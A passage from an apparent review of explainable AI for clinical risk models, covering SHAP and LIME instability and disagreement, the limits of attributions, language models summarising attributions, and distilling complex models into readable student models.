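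People's preferences are not a good guide to whether an explanation can be trusted. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated one variant of SHAP the clearest, although it fills in each absent input independently and so produces even more impossible combinations of input values.

Correlation also makes rankings unstable when a developer retrains the model. If two measurements carry the same information, one version of the model may rely mostly on haemoglobin and the next on haematocrit, with no difference in accuracy. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay stable after retraining and put every input in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

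They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models trained from different random starting points, and reporting interchangeable inputs as tied. This is useful for a researcher studying risk factors. But a hospital uses one model, and the average may not describe how that model makes its prediction for a particular patient.

### When explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 routinely used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees were concerned when methods chose different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect LIME's numbers to match SHAP's.

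The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. One neural network used seven inputs to classify defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 gave negatively correlated rankings of these inputs for some defendants. Agreement was even worse for news articles, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90. None of the data were clinical, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the methods would disagree about patients.

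LIME and SHAP can disagree about a prediction and both be accurate. In the invented model, a patient who is over 75 and has high blood pressure but no fibrillation has a risk of 9%. LIME, fitted to this patient and the three closest types, ranks the absence of fibrillation first, at −17 points, because fibrillation would raise the risk to 26%. SHAP, using a patient with no findings as the baseline, gives fibrillation zero because neither patient has it, and ranks age first, at 4.5 points. A doctor who saw the two lists without their settings could not reconcile them.

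Data scientists seem to have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies who use explanation methods, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Agreement between explainers can also be misleading. One study in Caterson and colleagues' review took the similarity of its LIME and SHAP explanations as a sign that they were stable. But KernelSHAP is a version of LIME's regression with different weights, so some similarity is expected. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model itself so that explainers agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but agreement is poor evidence of faithfulness when the model has been trained to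 produce it.

### Does a positive value mean that more would be worse?

A doctor who sees a positive SHAP value for lactate cannot safely infer that a slightly lower lactate would lower the predicted risk. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such inferences are unsafe for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

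A SHAP value does not show whether the predicted risk rises or falls as an input increases. Suppose a model uses only lactate, predicts a 15% risk on average, and predicts 20% for a patient with a lactate of 3. Completeness requires SHAP values to add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average, so the value for lactate must be +5 percentage points. It is +5 whether the predicted risk is still rising at a lactate of 3 or peaked at 2.5 and is now falling.

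The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Choose any two ways in which the prediction might vary with one input near the patient, such as rising and falling. If the class of models is rich enough, it contains a model of each kind with exactly the same attribution for that input. Any test that uses only the attribution to tell them apart must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the test correctly identifies each kind of model. The test is no better than tossing a coin, which gives 50% for both.

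The theorem depends on three conditions. The input must be a continuous measurement, or at least take many values, so the theorem does not cover the yes-or-no findings in the invented model. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood in question. The class of models must be flexible enough for predictions to change away from the patient while staying the same nearby. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

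It is also a worst-case result, which proves that misleading models exist but not that training on hospital data would produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked at average performance too. For a simple family of curves, *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, probably because they depend only on how the model behaves near the case being explained, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets covered patients; their subjects included wine, credit and handwritten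 digits.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) objects that these tests judge SHAP by a single value, when a curve of SHAP values across the neighbourhood would answer the same questions. It argues that SHAP's real limitation is how it handles interactions, which tests that change one input at a time cannot reveal. This is a fair defence of SHAP as a research tool, but a doctor looking at a waterfall plot sees only the single value.

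*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests plotting one input's SHAP values for many patients against the input itself. If patients with the same measurement have almost the same SHAP value, the plot shows how the prediction changes with that input. In one example, the SHAP value for chest pain during exercise ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among patients who had it, so other inputs were affecting it. In the invented model, the SHAP value for being over 75 ranges from 4 to 9.17, a clear warning against reading the plot this way.

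Restricting the model can also make an explanation more informative. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of models that could have produced the prediction. They proved that SHAP is not informative when the model could be any decision tree, but is when the tree is known to be shallow. A SHAP plot is therefore more useful if the developer also discloses how simple the model is.

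Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a lactate of 2 would lower the predicted risk, a doctor only needs to rerun the model with that value. Broader questions take more work. Suppose a model has ten inputs and its output never changes faster than they do. It takes about 20,000 runs to check whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%, with a sensitivity above 90% and no false alarms. A developer can feasibly do that many runs, but the ten numbers in a LIME or SHAP display can't replace them.

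### An attribution is not a treatment target

Rerunning a model with changed inputs shows how its prediction would change, but not what would happen to the patient. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) illustrates the difference with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In this example, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 10. Diabetes affects 15% of patients, and breakfast has no effect on who has it.

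Suppose the test result is 129. If the patient ate 35 units of carbohydrate, the expected result would be 99 without diabetes and 139 with it, so the probability of diabetes is about 91%. If the patient ate 85 units, the expected results would be 119 and 159, and the probability falls to 0.3%. A good model should therefore lower its prediction when the patient has eaten more, which gives carbohydrate a negative Shapley value. This is correct for prediction, because a large breakfast is another explanation for high glucose, but it would be absurd to treat it as advice to eat more carbohydrate.

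A better model or a more exact calculation would not remove the negative value. Martin and Haufe's alternative, cc-Shapley, gives carbohydrate no importance in this example, but it needs a diagram of which variables cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also relies on causal knowledge. For most risk models built from hundreds of items in a health record, nobody has a complete diagram.

Health records add another complication because they contain doctors' decisions as well as patients' symptoms. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, and a model can learn that patients with an unplanned lactate test are at high risk even before the result arrives. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from data leakage, where a model uses information from the future. Here, the order is already in the record when the model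 makes its prediction, but the model may be repeating the doctor's own suspicion as a risk score.

Yang and colleagues cite an evaluation of an early sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of health-record software. The model had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When the evaluators excluded predictions made after signs that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar comparison, an updated model's AUCs fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Yang and colleagues caution that excluding predictions also changes the mix of patients, so the fall does not measure exactly how much the model relied on clinical judgement.

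Even if SHAP correctly ranks the lactate order as the main reason for a high predicted risk, a doctor could still draw the wrong conclusion. Cancelling the test would lower the predicted risk without making the patient safer. Treatment can create similarly misleading associations, as when a pneumonia model linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Yang and colleagues note that feature importance cannot establish how much clinical judgement contributes to a model's performance. Researchers need to find out why each item was recorded and test the model at the stage of care where doctors would use it.

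Caterson and colleagues found that, despite these problems, most of the 76 studies emphasised using explanations to reason about causes, especially early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors knew little about the disease.

### A comparison on hospital records

Fan and colleagues tested explainers on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The three tasks were predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, they trained a transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. Of the nine combinations of model and task, gradient-weighted attention could explain only the six that used networks with attention.

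The study measured faithfulness by removing inputs and recording how far the predicted probability fell. Comprehensiveness is the fall after removing the inputs that an explanation marks as relevant, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall after removing the inputs it marks as irrelevant, so lower is better. The overall score is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

The invented patient has a 26% risk, which falls to 9% without fibrillation, so an explanation that marks only fibrillation as relevant has a comprehensiveness of 0.17. Removing the other two findings instead lowers the risk to 8%, so the sufficiency is 0.18 and the score is 0.17 × (1 − 0.18) = 0.14. An explanation that marks only high blood pressure scores 0.06 × (1 − 0.22) = 0.05.

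The table shows how often the method in each row scored higher than the one in each column, on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task:

| Method | Gradient-weighted attention | Integrated gradients | SHAP | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | – | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 of 6 | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
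| SHAP | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | – | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| LIME | 1 of 6 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 | – | 6 of 9 |

SHAP always beat a random ranking, so it did identify inputs that affected the prediction, but methods with access to the network's internals usually did better. LIME lost to a random ranking in three of nine comparisons, possibly in part because Fan and colleagues used only 200 altered copies per prediction, compared with the 5,000 Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing test. The counts don't show how large each win or loss was. Removing inputs can also create unrealistic records, so the test shares one of the weaknesses of the methods being compared.

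Explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality task would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention was much faster still. Fan and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME are computationally infeasible for such models, which is true for a developer examining an entire population. A doctor with one patient could wait for SHAP, since 300 hours works out at about 8 seconds per sample. The stronger argument against using SHAP and LIME on these networks is that more faithful methods are available, although a hospital that buys a closed commercial model may not be able to use them.

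### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers now give SHAP values to a language model, which turns them into a short report for the doctor. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, examined what happens when a patient has not had every test. He used data from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, 91 of whom developed Alzheimer's dementia within three years. The risk model used basic details, memory tests and four more expensive sources: an MRI scan, a PET scan for amyloid protein, a spinal fluid test and a gene test. Kamalov hid every combination of these four, recorded the explanations, then restored the results to see how the prediction actually changed.

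When a test result is missing, a model needs a substitute, such as the average result or a learned placeholder. SHAP gives that substitute an attribution as if it were an ordinary input. Across five ways of handling missing data, between 12% and 23% of the total attribution went to tests the patient had not had. When all four tests were missing, the share was 28% to 45%. Adding a marker for missing data gave the lowest shares, but they were still above zero.

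The model does use the value substituted for the missing PET scan, so SHAP is not wrong about the model here. But it would be a mistake to tell a doctor that the patient's PET scan raised the risk, because there was no scan.

The baseline matters here too. Kamalov filled in missing tests with their averages and also used average values as the SHAP baseline. The missing tests received no attribution, but only because the substitute and the baseline were identical. With a sample of real participants as the baseline, they received 18% of the attribution, although the predictions had not changed.

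Four language models then wrote 51,200 reports: three small open-weight Qwen models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The instructions ranged from a simple request to a fixed template with automatic checking. Kamalov recorded how often the reports acknowledged a missing test, and how often they were right about whether having that test would change the predicted risk by at least 10 percentage points:

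| Instructions | Missing tests acknowledged, Qwen | Missing tests acknowledged, Claude | Correct about the test's effect, Qwen | Correct about the test's effect, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 48% | 90% | 39% | 17% |
| Missing tests named | 88% | 88% | 27% | 6% |
| Fixed template | 85% | 95% | 41% | 82% |
| Template with checking | 84% | 95% | 69% | 99.9% |

Naming the missing tests made the Qwen models much more likely to mention them. It also reduced the share of their claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from 2.1% to 0.09%. But it occasionally led them to report a test as missing when the patient had taken it.

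Statements about which test to do next were much less reliable. The Qwen models usually claimed that a missing test would change the prediction, when only about a quarter of those tests did. Claude more often made the opposite mistake. The accuracy in the last row is unrealistically high because the checker had access to the hidden results and sent incorrect claims back for revision. A hospital would not have the result of a test that nobody has done, so it could only run the model on a range of plausible results and report how much the prediction varies.

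The language models also differed in how accurately they described the attributions. Kamalov used other language models to judge this, after comparing their judgements with annotations that a physician had confirmed. The Qwen models got the direction of an effect wrong in 12% to 14% of claims about direction, whichever instructions they received. With the simple request, 57% of their reports contained at least one such error. Claude made two errors in 4,228 claims. But even a language model that describes the attributions perfectly will repeat any that SHAP has assigned to a missing test, so the software should remove or label those values before requesting a report.

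## Can a simpler student model explain a complex teacher?

LIME and SHAP explain one prediction at a time with a few numbers. Distillation instead produces a student model that estimates the risk for any patient and is ideally simple enough for a doctor to read in full. The idea predates modern deep learning. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) cites work from 1996 in which Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees to copy a neural network's predictions.

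*Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* suggests that clinical experts are likely to believe a complex model if they find the if-then rules of its student tree sensible. But those rules are a reason to trust the model only if it behaves in the same way as the tree.

### From outcomes to soft labels

Distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on patients' records and outcomes, aiming only for good predictions.
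2. Run the teacher on a set of records and save the predicted risks. These are the soft labels. The outcomes themselves, each 0 or 1, are hard labels.
3. Fit the student to the soft labels, for example by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the teacher's.
4. Compare the two models on new patients. The closeness of their predictions is the student's fidelity.

A soft label contains more information than an outcome. Suppose patients with atrial fibrillation and no other finding have an 8% risk of heart failure, and the teacher has learned this correctly. A single soft label gives the student that 8% directly, while one patient's outcome shows only whether that patient developed heart failure. Even among 100 such patients, the share who develop it will typically differ from 8% by about 2.7 percentage points by chance, since √(0.08 × 0.92/100) is 0.027. The teacher can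 also label records with no known outcome, so the student can have far more training data.

The student copies the teacher's mistakes too. If the true risk were 15%, a perfect student would still predict 8%.

Developers often soften the labels further. *OC-Distill* (2026), a method for predicting risks in intensive care, divides the log-odds by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 changes a risk of 2% to 12.5% and a risk of 26% to 37%. When there are many possible diagnoses, softening makes it easier for the student to learn from the small probabilities of the unlikely ones.

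Researchers disagree about why soft labels help. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes one view, that they contain "dark knowledge" about which classes resemble each other. For example, a scan labelled 70% glioma and 25% meningioma shows that the teacher does not clearly separate these two tumours. Another view is that soft labels mainly discourage overconfidence, much as replacing every 0 with 0.05 and every 1 with 0.95 would. Knowledge about similarities between classes can hardly explain a benefit for a yes-or-no outcome, where each label is a single risk.

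### Three students of the same teacher

The invented heart-failure model can serve as a teacher with eight soft labels. The simplest student adds a fixed number of points for each finding. Least squares gives

risk = −1 + 9 (age) + 11 (fibrillation) + 3.5 (blood pressure),

which is the equation that LIME produced with equal weights. The match is no coincidence. LIME also fits a simple model to the risk model's predictions, so it is distillation around one patient, and with equal weights it becomes ordinary distillation.

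The next student adds an extra term for patients with both age over 75 and fibrillation, as additive models with pair terms do. The last one adds up effects on the log-odds scale instead of in percentage points:

| Findings | Teacher | Additive student | With one pair term | Additive in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | −1% | 1.25% | 2.2% |
| Blood pressure | 4% | 2.5% | 4.75% | 3.5% |
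| Age | 6% | 8% | 5.75% | 6.0% |
| Fibrillation | 8% | 10% | 7.75% | 7.7% |
| Age, blood pressure | 9% | 11.5% | 9.25% | 9.2% |
| Fibrillation, blood pressure | 11% | 13.5% | 11.25% | 11.7% |
| Age, fibrillation | 20% | 19% | 21.25% | 18.9% |
| All three | 26% | 22.5% | 24.75% | 26.9% |
| **R²** | – | **0.905** | **0.990** | **0.994** |

R² is the share of the variation in the teacher's risks that the student reproduces. The additive student's squared errors add up to 45 and the total variation is 473.5, so its R² is 1 − 45/473.5 = 0.905. Despite this high R², the student gives patients without findings an impossible risk of −1%. Its largest error, 3.5 points, is for the patient with all three findings, whose prediction a doctor would most want to understand.

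Adding the pair term fixes most of this, and so does changing the scale, which takes one fewer parameter. (The regression in the first section gave 36% for the patient with all three findings because it matched only the four types with at most one finding.) But the two better students lead to different explanations. In one, age and fibrillation together add 9 points beyond their separate effects. The other has no interaction, so age multiplies the odds by 2.8 for everyone, and fibrillation multiplies them by 3.6. Both students stay within 1.3 points of the teacher for every type of patient, so high fidelity doesn't identify a single correct account of how the teacher works.

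Fidelity also depends on the measure. The additive student ranks all eight types in the same order as the teacher, so the two have the same AUC, despite the −1%. If doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, the models agree on seven of the eight types. The exception is patients over 75 with high blood pressure, whose predicted risk is above 10% only in the student. With a threshold of 50%, even a student that predicted 0% for everyone would always agree with this teacher.

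### Students built for speed

Most developers use distillation to get a model that needs less computing power. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) used six large pretrained networks as teachers. These networks process the training patients' data again for every prediction, and hospitals often lack the graphics processors that the networks need. On 16 health datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, the teachers had average AUCs of 0.864 to 0.875, and boosted-tree students built with LightGBM had 0.860 to 0.865. The students took about 7 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor, while the fastest teacher took 187 on a graphics processor.

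These teachers were trained on the patients' outcomes, so their predictions for those patients are overconfident. Tanna and colleagues therefore divided the patients into five groups and labelled each group with a teacher trained only on the other four. This also matters for explanation, because otherwise the student would partly reproduce outcomes the teacher had memorised rather than how the teacher predicts for new patients.

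Each student had up to 300 trees, so a doctor would find it no easier to read than the teacher model. A logistic regression trained only on the outcomes had an average AUC of 0.857 and was about as well calibrated as the LightGBM students. A hospital that wanted a readable model would have lost little performance on average by using it, though the gap may have been larger on some datasets.

Soft labels did not always help. On five of the datasets, a small neural network trained only on outcomes had an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for the full method, which gave soft labels 70% of the weight and outcomes 30%. Including outcomes in training makes sense when the aim is speed, because they can correct the teacher's errors, but a student meant to explain the teacher should reproduce those errors and is better trained without outcomes.

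Some students don't receive all of their teacher's inputs, so they can't show how the teacher used the missing ones. The student in *OC-Distill* uses only vital signs, so that a hospital can run it without clinical notes. The student in *MaskTab* (2026), a model for tasks such as credit scoring, uses only inputs that people can interpret, but that student is still a neural network.

### Boosted trees for children on ventilators

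*Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain* (Che, Purushotham and colleagues, 2015), an early clinical study, aimed for student models that people could read. It used the records of 398 children with acute respiratory failure at a Los Angeles hospital, 80 of whom died within 60 days. Each record had 109 inputs: 27 facts such as demographics and the admission diagnosis, and 21 measurements for each of four days, minus two inputs that were always zero.

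They produced soft labels in two ways. The direct way was to save the neural network's own predicted risks. The indirect way was to take the numbers in the network's last hidden layer, fit a logistic regression from those numbers to the outcomes, and save the regression's risks. In both cases they then trained boosted trees to predict the soft labels from the original inputs. One teacher was an LSTM, and another was an autoencoder, a network that first learns to restore records with some values hidden. These are some of the results for predicting death:

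| Model | Trained on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | outcomes | 0.597 |
| Logistic regression | outcomes | 0.689 |
| Boosted trees | outcomes | 0.723 |
| LSTM | outcomes | 0.773 |
| Boosted trees | soft labels from the LSTM | 0.767 |
| Autoencoder with logistic regression | outcomes | 0.746 |
| Boosted trees | soft labels from the autoencoder with logistic regression | 0.779 |
| Single decision trees | soft labels from six teachers | 0.67 to 0.71 |

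The best student scored higher than the LSTM but had a different teacher, and the LSTM's own student scored slightly lower than the LSTM. These gaps between the leading models are too small to be meaningful, because the standard deviations across test runs were 0.06 to 0.08 and each test group included only about 16 children who died. The best student's score of 0.779 is also probably a little too high, because it was the highest of six. The improvement in boosted trees from 0.723 to about 0.77 is more interesting, because it suggests that soft labels helped them learn from very few deaths. The improvement did not fully carry over to a second task, based on ventilator-free days, where the LSTM's student had an AUC of 0.736, compared with 0.763 for boosted trees trained on outcomes.

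Che and colleagues chose boosted trees as student models partly because their rules are readable. Each student model had up to 100 trees with up to eight endpoints each, for a maximum of 800 endpoints. The paper shows the most important tree, but that tree contributes only part of each predicted risk. The lists of important inputs are easier to read. Average airway pressure on day 1 ranked near the top for most student models, but no input accounted for more than 7% of the total importance.

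The single trees were probably no more readable. Che and colleagues let them grow until all the training patients at each endpoint had the same label. Soft labels are nearly all different, so a tree could end up with almost one endpoint for each of its roughly 318 training patients. A small tree might have been readable, but Che and colleagues report no results for one.

The LSTM also received only the daily measurements, while its student could use all 109 inputs. The student could therefore have explained one of the LSTM's predictions with an admission diagnosis that the LSTM never received. The student's top four inputs were all daily measurements, but a student meant to explain its teacher should have no inputs that the teacher lacks.

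### Accuracy is not fidelity

Che and colleagues tested every student model's predictions against the children's actual outcomes, but did not measure how closely any student matched its teacher. Their results therefore support replacing the neural networks with boosted trees, but not using the trees to explain the networks.

A student can predict outcomes well without closely copying its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that student image classifiers often made very different predictions from their teachers, even when they were large enough to match them perfectly. A student that copies imperfectly can even be more accurate than a teacher of the same design. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation increased agreement with the teacher, but that this agreement correlated only weakly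 with the student's performance.

A good average can also hide poor copying for some groups of patients. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained small decision trees and additive models to copy predictions of death for 21,139 intensive-care patients. They used an AUC to measure how well each student reproduced its teacher's predictions, and compared the results for men and women:

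| Teacher | Student | Difference in AUC fidelity | Difference in percentage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Small tree | 8.1 points | 1.2 points |
| Neural network | Small tree | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Logistic regression | Additive model | 0.4 points | 0.9 points |
| Neural network | Additive model | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The tree copied the logistic regression much less evenly than it copied the neural network, although the regression is the simpler teacher. A likely reason is that a small tree divides patients into a few groups with sharp boundaries, whereas a regression adds up dozens of gradual effects. Percentage agreement barely shows this unevenness, probably because the teacher predicts survival for most patients, which any student can copy.

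Balagopalan and colleagues also proved a result that matters to anyone who uses a student to check a teacher for bias. Write each student prediction as the teacher's prediction plus an error. Then

student's gap between groups = teacher's gap + difference between the groups' average errors.

Suppose a teacher predicts an average risk of 10% for both men and women, but the student predicts 11% for men and 9% for women. An auditor who reads only the student would find a gap of 2 percentage points that the teacher doesn't have. A student can also hide a real gap. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the student's training data did not reliably reduce the difference in fidelity, and made it considerably larger for the tree that copied the logistic regression.

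### Training a network that a tree can copy

Wu and colleagues approached the problem from the other end, by training the teacher to be easy to copy. Their method, tree regularisation, minimises

prediction error + λ × average path length.

To measure path length, Wu and colleagues fit a decision tree to the network's current predictions and count the yes-or-no questions needed to reach a prediction for the average patient. A larger penalty weight λ gives a network whose predictions a shorter tree can reproduce. Small changes in the network can change the tree abruptly, so the path length has no usable gradient. They therefore trained a second small network to estimate the path length from the main network's parameters, and used the gradient of that estimate.

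They tested this on hourly data from 11,786 patients with sepsis, among other data. When the trees had average paths of 2 to 10 questions, the networks' AUCs were 0.05 to 0.1 higher than with the usual penalties on large parameters. Stand-alone trees of similar size were also less accurate than the networks. The trees made the same prediction as their networks in 90% of test cases for the need for a ventilator, 88% for death within 90 days and 81% for death in hospital.

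A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for death in hospital was stranger because it predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for others with it. This led to hypotheses about unrecorded factors that might have affected the training. But this tree also disagreed with its network in almost one case in five, so the odd branches may reflect either the network's behavior or errors in copying it. Running the network on those young patients would show which.

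### A smaller network for medical images

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Knowledge Distillation-Based Approach to Enhance Transparency of Classifier Models*, used a large image network, DenseNet121, as the teacher and a smaller network with five convolutional layers, meant to be readable, as the student. Each convolutional layer applies many filters to the image, and each filter produces a map of where it responds. The researchers averaged the maps in each layer and displayed the five averages as an account of how the student reached its decision.

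They compared these displays with SHAP and with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to highlight the regions of an image that affect a prediction. The accuracy figures are for the best of six students:

| Images | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Grad-CAM score | SHAP score | Layer averages score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour MRI | 98.8% | 97.5% | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.928 |
| Eye photographs | 98.4% | 93.5% | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.863 |
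| Alzheimer's MRI | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0.911 | 0.936 | 0.913 |

Jiang and colleagues call the scores in the last three columns fidelity. Each score is a model's confidence in the correct diagnosis for a deliberately altered image, divided by its confidence for the original, so a score near 1 means that the alteration hardly changed the model's confidence. The scores don't compare the student with the teacher. Grad-CAM and SHAP explained the teacher in this comparison, while the layer averages came from the student, so the columns describe different models.

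Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The three class scores behind the 0.928 figure have an average of 0.936, and the text gives the brain-tumour teacher's accuracy as 96.8%, while the table gives 98.8%. Jiang and colleagues randomly split the Alzheimer's images, including rotated and cropped copies, into training and test sets. Versions of the same scan could therefore appear in both sets and make both models look better than they are.

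The published formula for the soft part of the training also compares the teacher's output with the true labels instead of with the student's output. If the code follows the formula, the student learned from the true labels alone, and its accuracy shows what a small network can do without a teacher.

The displays have the same limitation as raw attention weights. A layer's average map is identical whichever diagnosis a doctor asks about, and it shows where filters responded but not whether this made a tumour more likely. In the last layer, the highlighted area covered most of the brain image. The student's clearest benefit is speed, as running SHAP on one image took about 15 seconds with the student and 68 with the teacher.

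Even a proper heat map of a student is weak evidence about its teacher. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) tested this on everyday photographs by distilling a 152-layer network into a 34-layer one under five settings. The students learned roughly where the teacher attended, but in every setting their attributions scored lower on fine detail than those of the same 34-layer network trained without a teacher.

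### One student for each patient

A single small formula often can't match a flexible teacher across all patients, but a separate formula for each patient might. LIME builds such formulas to explain the teacher's predictions. *Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) uses the formula itself to make the prediction.

For a new patient, their method gives each past patient a weight proportional to exp(−*d*), where *d* is the squared difference between the teacher's predictions for the two patients, divided by the variance of its predictions. It then fits a linear model to the past patients' real outcomes using these weights. The fit also includes the new patient as an extra data point, with the teacher's prediction in place of the unknown outcome. This point counts for more when the teacher is much more accurate than an ordinary linear model, or when few past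 patients are similar. If the teacher is no more accurate than the ordinary model, the method ignores the teacher and uses one linear model for everyone.

These neighbours are real patients with similar predicted risks, whereas LIME's are artificial records with similar findings. For the invented patient with a 26% risk, someone with a 20% risk would count 54% as much as someone with a 26% risk, and someone with an 11% risk only 2% as much. Nearly all the weight would fall on patients who are over 75 and have fibrillation. The local formula could show how much blood pressure matters among these patients, but they would provide little basis for estimating the effect of age.

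On 17 standard datasets, the local formulas achieved a median of 94% of the teacher's improvement over an ordinary linear model. All 17 involve predicting a quantity, such as a car's fuel economy, though the method can also predict yes-or-no outcomes. Craig and colleagues also predicted the activity of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, from 17,322 other genes in tumour samples. In 215 test patients, the local formulas explained 67% of the variation, about the same as the teacher, while a single linear model explained 58%.

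The typical local formula used 94 genes, which is too many for a person to follow. Craig and colleagues refitted each formula 100 times with a little random noise to see which genes were dependable. Only about 15 genes per patient appeared in more than 90% of the refits. A report listing those 15 would be short and fairly stable, but the prediction would still come from all 94.

A local formula produces the risk itself, so a doctor can check the arithmetic exactly. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why two patients have different formulas, because that depends on the black box that chose their neighbours. RETAIN has the same gap, since its contributions add up exactly but use weights from opaque networks.

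### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

If a hospital uses the additive student alone, the predicted risk for the patient with all three findings is 22.5%, and the sum −1 + 9 + 11 + 3.5 fully explains that prediction. The doctor then needs to know whether 22.5% is accurate, not how well the student copied its teacher. The hospital can only find out by comparing predictions with outcomes, as for any new risk model. The prediction of −1% for a patient with none of the findings would fail that test, because a risk can't be negative.

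If the hospital keeps the teacher and displays the student as an explanation, the doctor sees the teacher's risk of 26% with the student's reasons, which add up to 22.5%. A student that is right for 90% of patients may still be wrong about this one, and the patients it gets wrong may well be the unusual ones whose predictions raise questions.

Software could reduce the danger by showing both models' predicted risks and withholding the explanation when they differ too much. This takes little computation and is worth doing, but the models can predict similar risks for different reasons. For a patient over 75 with fibrillation, the student predicts 19% and the teacher 20%. The student attributes 9 points to age, yet the teacher's prediction would fall by 12 points without it. Detecting this difference requires rerunning the teacher with the age finding changed, which answers the doctor's question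 without the student. Keeping a student alongside its teacher is more useful to developers, who can use the student's rules to decide where to test the teacher.

Replacing the teacher with the student can reduce accuracy. On Jiang and colleagues' eye photographs, the student made about five more errors per 100 images than the teacher, and a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis to the more readable one. If the student is accurate enough to replace the teacher, the teacher is useful only for training the student, and may not be necessary even for that. Training on soft labels seemed to help Che and colleagues' boosted trees, but it made Tanna and colleagues' small neural network worse. A developer can test whether soft labels help by training the same readable model with and without them and comparing both versions on new patients.

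## How can a risk model be built so that it can be read directly?

A hospital that wants a readable model can train it directly on patients' outcomes instead of on another model's predictions. Doctors have long used logistic regression, decision trees and bedside points scores, which are readable because they leave out detail. Newer readable models are designed to include some of that detail.

### What the classical models leave out

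Logistic regression gives each measurement one coefficient, so the log-odds can only rise or fall in a straight line. This doesn't suit body temperature in pneumonia, where very low and very high readings are both dangerous. The usual remedy is to divide a measurement into ranges and give each range its own coefficient. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which medical experts divided age into ten ranges, from 18–39 to 89 and over. The predicted risk is then flat within each range and jumps at every boundary.

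A decision tree represents combinations of risk factors well but separate effects badly. For the invented heart-failure model, a tree could split patients by fibrillation and then by age, which gives four groups with average risks of 3%, 7.5%, 9.5% and 23%. High blood pressure raises the risk in all four groups, so the tree would have to repeat the blood-pressure split four times, producing eight final groups, one for each row of the table.

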